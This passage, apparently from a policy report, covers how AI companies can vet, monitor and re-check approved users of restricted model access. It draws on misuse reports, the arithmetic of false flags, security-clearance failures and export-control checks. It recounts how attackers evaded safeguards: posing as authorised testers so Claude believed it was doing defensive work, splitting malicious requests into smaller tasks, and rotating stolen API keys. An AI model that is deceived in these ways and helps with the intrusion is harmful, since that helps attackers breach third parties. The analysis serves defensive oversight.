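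The user's own explanation doesn't help much either. Approved users who say they are doing authorised testing are usually telling the truth, but attackers often pose as security professionals. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group whose operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortionist who gave Claude a file of standing instructions with a similar story about authorised testing under support contracts. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a hacking group that told Gemini, Google's model, to act as a senior security auditor and used invented scenarios to get help finding flaws in routers and similar devices.

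The tools don't distinguish attackers from legitimate penetration testers either. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source penetration testing programs, so a list of suspicious tools based on that case would flag the whole profession.

Biology has the same problem. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides and software to optimise them. The stated aim was new painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered molecules that paralyse. The biology classifier allowed most of this work by design, because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably determine intent in such fields, and that providers also need some retained data and information about the account and the institution.

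Scope is easier to check than intent because the customer's application already describes it. If a tester aims an exploit at a foreign ministry that has no contract with their firm, the activity is suspicious even if the code is ordinary.

### Signals and the failures they can show

No single signal detects all five failures described earlier: an applicant lies, an honest user later begins misusing access, a thief takes the credentials, a user shares or resells access, and legitimate work gradually moves beyond the approved scope.

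| Signal | Failures it can show | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Targets outside the declared systems | Drift, lying, turning, some thefts | A new client or subsidiary missing from the file |
| Change from the user's past pattern | Turning, theft, sharing | A new project or role |
| Sign-ins that don't fit one person | Theft, sharing, resale | Travel, a company VPN, an agent running overnight |
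| Unusual volume | Resale, theft, turning | A large test or new automation |
| Links between accounts | Lying, resale, a removed user coming back | A shared office, contractor or university network |
| Prohibited requests | Lying, turning, theft | A realistic training exercise |

Software can identify the targets in a session, such as domain names, network addresses and products, and compare them with those listed in the customer's file. This works best for an in-house team approved for its own systems, because the list is short and changes slowly. The comparison would probably have exposed the espionage group too, because its roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and few testing firms could show permission from all of them.

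Outside testing firms are harder to check because their clients keep changing. The company could ask these firms to register each test before it starts, giving the address range and end date but not the client's name. Registration would take the firms some time, but it would spare honest testers many false positives.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends a similar check on the customer's side for developers whose agents can take sensitive actions. The developer's software compares each proposed action with the approved scope before the agent carries it out. It denies unauthorised actions, pauses ambiguous ones for a person to approve, and stops everything if the check itself isn't working. This should catch a lot of actions that drift outside the scope, but the customer sets the limits, so a dishonest administrator can set them as wide as they like.

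Scope checks also miss misuse when the target is within scope, for example when an employee attacks their own employer. They are of little help with vulnerability research on widely sold products, because the researcher works on a copy in a lab and no victim's address appears. In the operation against roughly 50 organisations mentioned earlier, Anthropic found an automated workflow that examined network appliances and produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month, which would also be a good result for a legitimate research team. One of the operators had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another, so a reviewer might have found an application for access from them plausible.

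The company can learn each user's usual hours, tools and kinds of task, and look for changes. This can reveal a stolen account or an honest user who has started misusing their access, but it won't reveal an applicant who lied from the start, because misuse is part of that person's normal pattern. New users have no pattern yet, so the company has to compare them with other people who do the same job.

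A history without signs of misuse is only mildly reassuring. A team of Russia-based freelancers opened accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began building software for an attack drone swarm in mid-May. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight had done only ordinary freelance work.

Sudden changes in activity are normal for consultants, who may test a bank's systems in March and a water company's in April. A change is more suspicious if the user's device or country changes at the same time.

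Account records can show signs that credentials have been stolen or shared, such as two sign-ins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in time, an unfamiliar device, or a switch from office hours to round-the-clock use. Round-the-clock use is weaker evidence now that people leave agents running overnight. These checks don't require anyone to read a prompt, so a company can run them on every approved user with little loss of privacy.

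An account's mix of subjects may also reveal that it is shared. Anthropic found an account that had drafted a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The operator's logins led to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. On an access tier, a dozen unrelated research programmes under one user's login would suggest similar sharing.

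Theft can be much harder for the AI company to see. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, running the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The attacker rotated among the keys so that the requests mixed with those of the real owners. In such cases, the owners may be the only ones who can tell which requests aren't theirs, so AI companies should give customers a usable view of their own activity.

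Anthropic reports that some criminal groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking actor attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

The espionage group's activity peaked at thousands of requests, with several operations a second, which convinced Anthropic that software was performing most of these tasks. Anthropic also noticed that far more data went into Claude than text came out, because the group was using it to analyse stolen information. I find that imbalance more informative than the number of requests, although an incident responder feeding in a client's logs would produce it too.

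A high volume of prompts, on its own, mostly shows that someone has automated the work. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. An approved defender might have an agent work through the same flaws to find which of their own systems need patching.

Counting requests per account can also make a large operation look small. One illicit distillation campaign, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The operators spread these over more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, so each account averaged fewer than 860 exchanges a day, which a busy agent could reach in a morning.

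**Links between accounts.** Investigators find operations like this by connecting accounts through shared networks, payment details or near-identical instructions. In an access tier, these links would help most when someone the company removed comes back through a new firm, or when an approved user is working for someone the company turned down. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform for virologists, and the operator regained access within days.

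A link to a banned account is weak evidence against a user, though, because security researchers share offices and contractors, and many people in a university department may sign in from one IP address. Such a link justifies checking the account records but doesn't by itself justify reading the user's prompts.

The company also has to tell people apart within one customer. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI recommends that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable code for the end user, which the developer scrambles to hide names and email addresses. If a customer hasn't supplied identifiers and its traffic crosses the cyber thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation. Identifiers may let OpenAI restrict only the person responsible. OpenAI doesn't require them in general, but an access tier should, because they protect honest colleagues with very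 little loss of privacy.

**Prohibited requests.** Some requests, such as those for help with extortion, are prohibited in every tier. They are stronger evidence of misuse than requests for exploit code because honest testers seldom need to make them. However, a team rehearsing its employer's response to ransomware might well want a realistic ransom note.

People who state their bad intentions tend to be careless. OpenAI's report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes some workers at a Cambodian scam operation who gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Anthropic treats open malice as a sign that the user isn't very sophisticated. An approved professional with bad intentions will usually avoid stating them.

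A blocked request can be a useful lead. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affected its transmission and its ability to evade immunity. The application suggested that the virologists were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated and found the virologists' platform, which served dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The mismatch between civilian researchers and a military institute would be just as informative if the applicant were an approved biologist.

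Investigators should also look at what an account does after a refusal, because a system that treats the refusal as a success and stops checking will miss any later misuse. Anthropic found an Iranian actor using free accounts across 16 single-person organisations to build malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the actor broke the work into smaller tasks.

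### What raised the alarm in published cases

The companies' misuse reports show how some of these signals work in practice. The cases below are the most informative about detection. "Not given" means the company's account omits the detail.

| Case | What raised the alarm | How long it ran | Accounts or victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, Anthropic, August 2025 | Ad hoc threat hunting | At least a month | At least 17 organisations potentially affected |
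| Attacks on Vietnamese infrastructure, Anthropic, August 2025 | Ad hoc threat hunting | Nine months | Telecoms providers, government databases and farm management systems; no count |
| North Korean malware group, Anthropic, August 2025 | Automated checks on new accounts | Stopped before the first prompt | Four accounts |
| Chinese state espionage, Anthropic, November 2025 | Sustained attack activity | Not given; the investigation took ten days | About 30 targets, a handful of confirmed intrusions |
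| Romance scam, OpenAI, February 2026 | Not given | Not given | Probably hundreds of victims a month |
| Virologists' platform, Anthropic, September 2026 | A blocked biology request | Not given | Dozens of researchers |
| Hacktivist with stolen keys, Anthropic, September 2026 | Not given | A month | 42 targets, at least 14 breached |
| Political posts in Kenya, Anthropic, September 2026 | A tip from OpenAI | Not given | One account |

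People, rather than automated alarms, found several of the worst cases. Investigators found the Vietnamese campaign, which had lasted nine months, through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning they searched without waiting for an alarm. Anthropic built new detection systems after both cases, so similar attacks might trigger an alarm today. But finding the first example of a new kind of misuse will often depend on someone being curious enough to look.

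Tips from outside were just as important. OpenAI began investigating another Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). A tip from investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner led Anthropic to an account producing propaganda in the Central African Republic. Anthropic also learned of the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview from a tip. The best tips about approved users will usually come from the customer's own security team and from people whose systems have been attacked, so both need an easy way to reach the AI company.

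Automated systems did best against offenders whom others had already identified. The North Korean group used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had published. Anthropic's systems immediately banned two of the group's four accounts, and the group abandoned the other two. Anthropic also used Clio, its tool for analysing conversations while protecting users' privacy, to find a Russian-speaking malware developer. Samples of that developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, within two hours of Claude writing the code. A company that reviews flags once a day can catch such a developer but can't prevent the first release.

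Companies often leave important details about detection out of their reports. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts probably run from China, but omits what exposed them and how many accounts there were. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since offenders also read the reports. The victim counts are also uncertain. OpenAI's estimate for the romance scam relies mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify it.

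A bigger problem with applying these cases to access tiers is that most of the accounts had never been vetted. Many of the offenders gave themselves away by hiding their location, using throwaway email addresses or buying access from account farms. Anthropic banned the venom researcher, and another who was redesigning toxins, for using Claude from unsupported regions. If an approved scientist in a supported country did the same work under their own name, the company would have no such easy reason to act. But it would know the scientist's employer and declared project, which it rarely knows for an ordinary account.

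The reports also contain only the misuse that companies caught and chose to publish, so we can't use them to estimate what share the companies missed. The missed cases are probably harder to spot than the published ones. One campaign that Anthropic found lasted nine months, and others may have lasted longer.

### Why most flags will be false

Even a very good detector will produce mostly false flags if misuse is rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 approved users, 10 of whom misuse their access in a year. A detector that flags 90% of the people misusing access and 1% of the honest users would flag 9 misusers and about 100 honest users.

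| Stage | Misusing access | Honest | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approved users | 10 | 9,990 | |
| After the detector | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| After a second review | About 7 | About 5 | 59% |

The detector flags 9 of the 10 people misusing access, but it also flags 1% of the 9,990 honest users, which is about 100 people. Only 9 of the roughly 109 flags are correct.

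If *p* is the share of approved users who misuse their access, *d* is the share of misusers that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of honest users that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *p* = 0.001, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, about 8.3% of flags are correct.

The formula implies that reducing false positives is a better use of effort than improving detection. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases the share of correct flags to only 9%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% increases it to 47%.

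The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on the base rate of misuse, which is still unknown for access tiers. If 100 of the 10,000 users were misusing their access, 48% of the flags would be correct, but if only one were, less than 1% would be.

A group that looks suspicious may be doing mostly ordinary work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity it associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had notable potential for harm.

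Suppose that a second review keeps 80% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 7 true flags and 5 false ones, so 59% of the remaining flags are correct. But the review also dismisses about two of the nine real cases that the detector flagged. Including the one that the detector missed, nearly three of the ten misusers are not caught.

This improvement depends on the second review using different evidence. The review in the example has a likelihood ratio of 16 (80% divided by 5%), but it multiplies the odds of misuse by that much only if its mistakes are independent of the detector's. A second model that flags the same exploit code for the same reason adds very little, so it is much more useful to check the client's authorisation or the sign-in records.

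**Repeated checks.** The 1% error rate also needs a stated time period. If each honest user had an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged every week, the chance of getting through a year without a flag would be 0.99^52, or about 59%. Of 10,000 honest users, roughly 4,100 would get at least one false flag during the year, and the company would have to deal with about 100 false flags every week.

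False flags aren't independent in practice, because the same unusual but legitimate work tends to set off the detector repeatedly. If they were completely concentrated, the same 100 people would be flagged every week and everyone else would never be flagged. The real pattern is somewhere between independence and complete concentration. Where it falls matters a great deal to those 100 people, who probably include some of the most specialised researchers in the programme.

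Requiring several flags before acting helps with random errors but not with errors that recur for the same team. For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI sorts requests by risk and warns an organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access. An honest team whose normal work crosses the threshold will keep crossing it, so the company needs to record why it cleared the team's earlier flag and adjust the detector to the team's approved scope.

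False flags also threaten honest users' privacy. If reviewers opened the conversations behind every flag, they would read the work of about 100 honest professionals, including their clients' secrets, to find 9 people misusing their access. It would be better to check each flag against account records and the declared scope first, and to open the conversations only if those don't explain it.

### How accurate measured detectors are

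The 90% and 1% in the example are assumptions, and no AI company appears to have published the real figures for its approved users. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research and expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic, but it gives no error rate.

The best published figures for misuse classifiers come from general traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that Anthropic had trained to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attempts from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) cut the refusal rate on real traffic to 0.05% with a system that uses less compute.

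A false-positive rate of 0.05% per request adds up across a user's requests, which matters because companies suspend users. If the errors were independent, an honest user who sent 1,000 requests a year would have a 39% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. The rate would presumably be much higher for a cyber classifier applied to red teams, whose ordinary work is what the classifier is designed to detect. These studies also measured how well the classifiers block forbidden answers, which is easier than recognising that an approved user has begun to misuse permitted ones.

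Research on insider threats is closer to this problem because it looks for changes in a trusted person's behaviour. Companies rarely share records of real cases, so researchers mostly use artificial data, especially simulated records of employees' logins, emails, file copying and web browsing from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University. *Chimera* (Yu et al., 2025) used AI agents to simulate the staff of three organisations and produce more realistic logs. It tested existing detectors using F1 scores, which combine the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and the detectors averaged 0.99 on the CERT data but only 0.83 on the new data.

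Even an F1 score of 0.83 would be far too optimistic for an access tier, because F1 depends on the base rate. In one widely used version of the CERT data, 70 of 1,000 employees are malicious insiders, a base rate of 7%. The detector in the example, which catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of honest users, would score about 0.89 on that population. Among 10,000 approved users with 10 offenders, it would score 0.15. A company that buys or builds a detector should therefore ask what share of honest users it flags in a year, in each tier, and treat a high F1 score from a laboratory test as nearly irrelevant.

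## Re-checking people and organisations after approval

Monitoring an account shows what a user does with a model, but not that the user left the approved firm last month, that the firm has a new owner, or that a colleague is now worried about the user. An AI company learns such things only if it checks again or makes somebody responsible for telling it. Governments have long faced this problem with security clearances, which let people see classified information for years after a first check.

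### Three people who kept their access

Jack Teixeira was an IT specialist with a Top Secret clearance in an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The FBI arrested him in April 2023 for sharing classified documents on Discord, a chat platform, and he later pleaded guilty. According to the Air Force Inspector General's 2023 report, his supervisors had already seen him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and told him in October to stop looking into material he didn't need for his job. In January 2023 a colleague saw him looking at such material again.

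The inspector general found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was leaking, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. But some deliberately withheld part of what they knew from security officers, partly because they feared an overreaction. Teixeira kept his access because the people who could have removed it didn't hear about most of the incidents. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, according to WBUR (2023).

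Aaron Alexis, an IT contractor with a Secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. Seattle police had arrested him in 2004 for shooting out the tyres of a stranger's car. He left the arrest off his clearance form. The background investigators never obtained the police report and recorded only that he had deflated the tyres. The Navy gave him the clearance in 2008. His commanders knew of later arrests, one of them for firing a gun in his apartment, but didn't report them to the office that handled clearances. Because the next review was ten years away, the clearance was still valid after he left the Navy, and he used it at a civilian employer.

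Six weeks before the shooting, Alexis told police in Newport, Rhode Island, that people were following him and sending vibrations into his body with a microwave machine. The police told the local naval base. His employer, a subcontractor called The Experts, withdrew his access for about two days and spoke to his mother, who described earlier episodes of paranoia. It then restored his access without telling the Navy. The Navy's investigation concluded that Alexis would have lost his access to secure sites if his employer had reported him.

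Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick. The FBI concluded that he alone sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008, apparently by suicide, after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him, so no court tried the case. A separate scientific panel found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove his guilt (KUNC, 2011).

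CBS News' *Panel: Security Probe Missed Clues In Anthrax Case* (2011) summarises the findings of a court-authorised panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, that examined how Ivins had kept his access to anthrax. He had a long psychiatric history, which he omitted from the laboratory's annual medical forms. He did name a former psychiatrist on his disclosure forms and sign waivers giving access to his records, but investigators never interviewed her or read the records. Colleagues saw his condition worsen in his last months at work and didn't report it. The Army didn't require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, the year after he died. These lapses matter even if Ivins was innocent, because the panel believed his history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance.

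The investigators who screened Ivins failed to collect information they could have obtained by asking, while Teixeira's unit had the information but failed to act on it. Both failures occurred with Alexis, first when nobody obtained the police report and later when his employer decided not to report what it knew. Extra checks would have helped with Ivins and with Alexis when he was younger. They would have done little about Teixeira, or about Alexis in his last weeks, because somebody already knew enough and didn't tell the person who could respond.

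An AI company could easily repeat the second kind of failure. It might send every customer an annual questionnaire but assign nobody to read the answers, or learn from an account manager that a client's red team has quit but never tell the staff who run the access tier.

### How many American spies already had a clearance

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. It uses a database of American spies kept by PERSEREC, the US defence department's research centre for personnel security. About two-thirds of the 209 had already passed a check, as 138 held a clearance when they began offending. Another 62 didn't, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

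That share fell from 75% among those who began before 1980 to 55% among those who began in 1990 or later. One likely reason is that authorities now treat more kinds of offence as espionage, including export violations by people who never needed a clearance. Many of the 62 also relied on someone else's access, or on access they used to have. Twenty-one had an accomplice with a clearance, ten worked from memories of classified material, and two had kept documents to sell.

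These figures show how many known spies had clearances. They don't measure the share of cleared people who spy, which is probably tiny, since only 37 of the cleared offenders began spying between 1990 and 2015, in a country with millions of clearance holders.

Money was a motive for 45% of those who began in the 1980s but 28% of those who began later, and 68% of the later group were not paid. Divided loyalties came second at 22%, followed by disgruntlement and the wish to please someone. In the later group, 60% volunteered, and family or friends, rather than a foreign intelligence service, recruited four in ten of the rest.

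Some betrayals followed personal crises. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, who spied for Cuba for 30 years, met after failed marriages and a car accident in which he had killed a teenage girl. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor, began giving secrets to a Chinese graduate student after they became lovers. But broken marriages and unwise affairs are very common among people who never betray anyone, so they are weak evidence of betrayal. Similarly, no member of the panel on Ivins believed that a profile of a bioterrorist exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

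Both cases also show how a determined person can get past a re-check. Bishop had to disclose his contacts with foreigners, and he listed his lover under a masculine version of her name. Kendall Myers was already a Cuban agent when he looked for a job with access to secrets, on his handlers' instructions. The State Department later raised his clearance from Secret to Top Secret.

### From periodic reviews to continuous vetting

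The US government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. It has largely replaced those reviews with continuous vetting, an automated, ongoing check of records about clearance holders. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, searches criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records. An FBI service called Rap Back reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints are on file, and DCSA (2026) announced the extension of Rap Back to the wider contractor workforce in February. Employing agencies also contribute what they know, and clearance holders still update their questionnaire every five years.

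DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. By then, 78% of the workforce the government intends to cover was in continuous vetting, including the people in national security posts. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that about 948,000 contractor employees were enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies nearly four million people overall.

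Problems do seem to surface sooner. The Performance Accountability Council oversees the reform, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* cites DCSA's estimate that problems come to light three years earlier for high-risk posts and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. These numbers look a little high. If problems arose at random times, the next review would be two and a half years away on average under a five-year cycle and five years away under a ten-year cycle. Late reviews could explain the difference, but the council doesn't give DCSA's method.

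For every 100 people enrolled, the system produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter. At that rate, an AI company with 10,000 approved users would receive around 450 alerts a year. Most would concern matters such as debts and arrests, which may be unrelated to how the person uses a model.

Handling the alerts has proved harder than generating them. In *Personnel Vetting*, her testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, Czyz (2026) said that alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 by the third quarter of fiscal 2025. The government had spent $2.4 billion on the new computer system and the old ones it was meant to replace by 2019. The new system is now due to be finished in 2027, and the whole reform in 2028 instead of 2026.

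The backlog has since grown. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows that the number of alerts awaiting a fuller investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. In its main report for the same quarter, the Council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor". These delays also harm honest people. A security manager at the contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new posts, Jamison reports. At the Department of Homeland Security, 92% of the alerts handled in the latest quarter were low-risk.

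GAO also doubts the statistics. Its *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 figures that seven agencies had supplied for oversight of the clearance process and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. Among the figures on continuous vetting, the share was 86%. In July 2026 GAO said the intelligence director's office had still not fixed the problem. The council's figures for earlier detection may be sound, but they have little independent support.

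Continuous vetting would have had mixed results in the three cases. An arrest alert in 2010 might well have prompted a new review of Alexis's clearance. His call to the Newport police led to no arrest, so Rap Back would have missed it. Teixeira's note-taking left no trace in any police or financial database, and neither did Ivins's appointments with psychiatrists. Automated checks mainly fix failures to collect information, and only information that outside institutions already record. They don't help when a supervisor fails to report a concern.

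### What an AI company can re-check

An AI company can use the same method, frequent automated checks backed by a duty to report, without checking the same records. Five facts about an approved user are relevant and available.

- **Employment.** The employer can confirm it. A bounced message to a work address is a useful early sign that someone has left.
- **Company ownership.** Public registers show changes, often late, and some reveal little about who ultimately controls a firm.
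- **Sanctions lists.** These name people and companies with whom a government forbids business. Names often match by coincidence, so a person has to confirm each match.
- **Certifications and accreditations.** Many issuers run public directories. A lapsed certificate usually means an unpaid fee, so it justifies an email and no more.
- **Seat lists.** The customer says who should have access, and the AI company compares the list with the accounts that do.

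The law limits the use of credit files, health records and police records in re-checks. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act allows credit reports only for specified purposes, and the GDPR restricts the use of health and criminal records much more tightly than the use of ordinary personal data.

A company probably shouldn't ask for these records, even where it could obtain them with the user's consent. The panel on Ivins recommended medical waivers for people seeking or keeping clearances, which is defensible for a government laboratory that stores anthrax. But a software supplier has no clinicians to interpret a diagnosis, and a tester who expects the supplier to read their file may avoid seeing a doctor. The company would also be collecting sensitive facts about thousands of honest people to get very weak evidence about a few. Without the records, it could miss some warning signs, because debt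 and illness sometimes do come before a betrayal. However, the user's employer is better placed to notice these, and the user's activity is better evidence of misuse.

### The duty to report changes

Some changes don't appear on any register, so the customer has to report them. OpenAI requires this in its participant terms for Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot for vetted business customers. Customers must tell OpenAI in writing about material changes to the information on their application form, and failing to do so is a material breach of contract. They must also notify OpenAI immediately if they reasonably suspect that someone has used their credentials without permission or for an unapproved purpose. OpenAI can demand further documents or assurances before it lets access continue.

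Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies, but it publishes no renewal interval for its cyber tiers. Unless Anthropic has an unpublished one, a customer whose account shows no sign of misuse might never be reviewed again.

OpenAI's terms are a good start, but they may discourage the reports that OpenAI asks for. If a customer's credentials are used in a prohibited way, the customer has to compensate OpenAI for any third-party claims that result, and the contract's usual limits on liability don't apply. A manager who finds that a tester has lent out a login is therefore asked to report something that could lose the firm its access and a lot of money. Teixeira's supervisors kept quiet when they had less to lose. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026), a proposal for laboratories that do potentially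 dangerous biology, warns that heavy surveillance can discourage people from reporting concerns and errors. It recommends confidential reporting channels and protection from reprisals.

An AI company could promise that a customer who reports a lapse promptly won't lose its tier for that lapse alone, unless somebody acted maliciously. It should also say exactly which changes count and give a deadline, perhaps five working days. "Material changes" could mean anything from a takeover to a new office manager. A short list would cover most of what matters:

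- a new owner or controlling investor
- a new team lead or administrator
- a seat holder who leaves or moves to unrelated work
- a move to another country
- new kinds of client or target
- the loss of an accreditation that supported the application

Any of these should trigger an early review, and so should a sanctions match, a stolen credential, a long-dormant account that suddenly becomes active, or a concern from a colleague. An early review can be one email and needn't interrupt anyone's work. Firms change hands and people change jobs often, and honest customers will stop reporting these changes if every report leads to a week without the tool.

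### Checks by the company and checks by the employer

The employer sees its staff every day, so it knows who has resigned or stopped turning up, and it can run a background check under employment law without sharing the results. But it wants to keep its access and its reputation, and its managers may like the employee. The Experts, Alexis's employer, knew more about his state of mind in August 2013 than any government database recorded, and still restored his access.

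The AI company has no loyalty to the individual and can compare many customers, so it may notice that one tester holds seats at two firms. But it knows almost nothing about the person, and asking for more means accumulating more private information.

US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens share the vetting of staff with the FBI. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes how the laboratory's responsible official requests access for a named person, who submits a form and fingerprints for the FBI to check. The laboratory vouches for the person's need for access, and the FBI, as an outside body with legal authority, checks their records. US rules also limit each approval to three years, so the person's access has to be justified again to continue.

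AI companies can't call on the FBI in this way, but they can split the task similarly. The AI company should check what outsiders can verify, such as ownership, sanctions, registrations and accreditations. The employer should check its people and certify a list of names, signed by someone outside the team that uses the model. The AI company then needs only a yes or no for each name and the date of the last background check. At each renewal, it can ask for proof on a few names chosen at random. A sole trader has no employer to certify them, which is one good reason to keep individuals in the lowest tier, as Anthropic does.

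### Schedules for three customers

No study has established the best intervals for re-checking users in an access tier. The intervals below are based on how quickly each fact changes and how easy it is to check.

| Check | Individual researcher | 40-person testing firm | Critical-infrastructure team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions lists | Daily | Daily, including owners | Daily, including owners |
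| Who holds access | User confirms job and country every six months | Monthly seat list | Daily automatic comparison with the staff directory, monthly sign-off |
| Ownership and registration | Not applicable | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Certifications and accreditations | On expiry | On expiry | On expiry |
| Approved scope | Yearly | Every six months | Every six months, and before work on a new type of system |
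| Full renewal | Yearly | Yearly, with sampled proof | Yearly, with proof for every seat |

Take an independent researcher with defensive access who finds flaws in open-source software. Twice a year she spends five minutes answering three questions about where she works, which country she lives in and whether her projects have changed. If she joins a company that sells surveillance tools, she should report it within days, and if she forgets, she still has to say where she works on the next form. If she lies, the AI company probably won't find out from the form, but it will have a dated false statement to rely on later. At renewal she repeats the identity check, and the AI company keeps the result and the date but deletes the new photographs.

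The testing firm has 24 seats. If people leave at random times, a former employee keeps access for about two weeks on average with a monthly list, compared with six months with a yearly review. Single sign-on, where one company login controls every service, can end access the same day if the firm closes the leaver's account promptly. It doesn't show when a tester has moved to the sales team, so the firm still needs the monthly list.

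At renewal, the AI company can test whether the firm maintains that list honestly by asking for proof of employment for a random sample of names. If three of the 24 people listed have left, a sample of six has a 60% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12 has an 89% chance. The larger sample is worthwhile for a firm whose last list contained an error. If an investor buys control of the firm in August, the contract requires the firm to give notice within five working days. If it doesn't, the quarterly register check in October may reveal the purchase. The AI company should then ask who the investor is and whether the firm's clients or targets will change.

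The third customer, which has the most permissive access, is a team of 15 who test the control systems of a power grid. The AI company should require proof for each person, because the team is small and a mistake could do great damage. Some of the team may hold security clearances and already be in continuous vetting. The AI company should never ask for the contents of an alert from that vetting. The employer can instead certify that each person is still eligible to work on the systems, which gives the AI company the useful part of the government's checks without the private details.

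Shutting this team out by mistake is also dangerous. If its renewal falls during an attack on the grid, an automatic lapse could take away a defensive tool when the team most needs it. A 30-day extension, with the team's security lead confirming the seat list by phone, would avoid that. For the other two customers, access should stop when a renewal is overdue and two reminders have gone unanswered.

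A review schedule is useful only if the company has enough staff to keep to it. k4i's *DOD Has Known About the DCSA Workforce Gap for Years and Has Not Acted*, a summary of an April 2026 GAO report on defence contractors, says that DCSA completed only about a third of its required security reviews in fiscal 2023. An AI company with 600 approved organisations would have to complete 50 renewals a month to review each one yearly. If it can complete only 20, it should automate more of the renewals for defensive tiers and focus its reviewers on the offensive ones.

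## Auditing what the access was used for

A renewal shows that the right people still hold access. To learn what they used it for, the AI company has to look at some of their work and compare it with what they were permitted to do. Export-control agencies face the same task with machines, chips and weapons that have already left the country. They run end-use checks to inspect whether the declared user has the controlled item and is using it for the declared purpose.

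### How an end-use check works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes how a check works. A specialist picks out risky shipments or buyers from shipping records, licences and intelligence reports, and a supervisor approves the choice. An officer then arranges a visit through the US embassy and the host government, confirms at the site that the item is present and in proper use, and collects evidence such as photographs and invoices.

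Some checks happen before the bureau grants a licence and establish whether the buyer is genuine. Others happen after shipment and establish where the item went. The officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision:

- **Favourable:** the user is complying with the licence and the rules.
- **Unfavourable:** there are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use.
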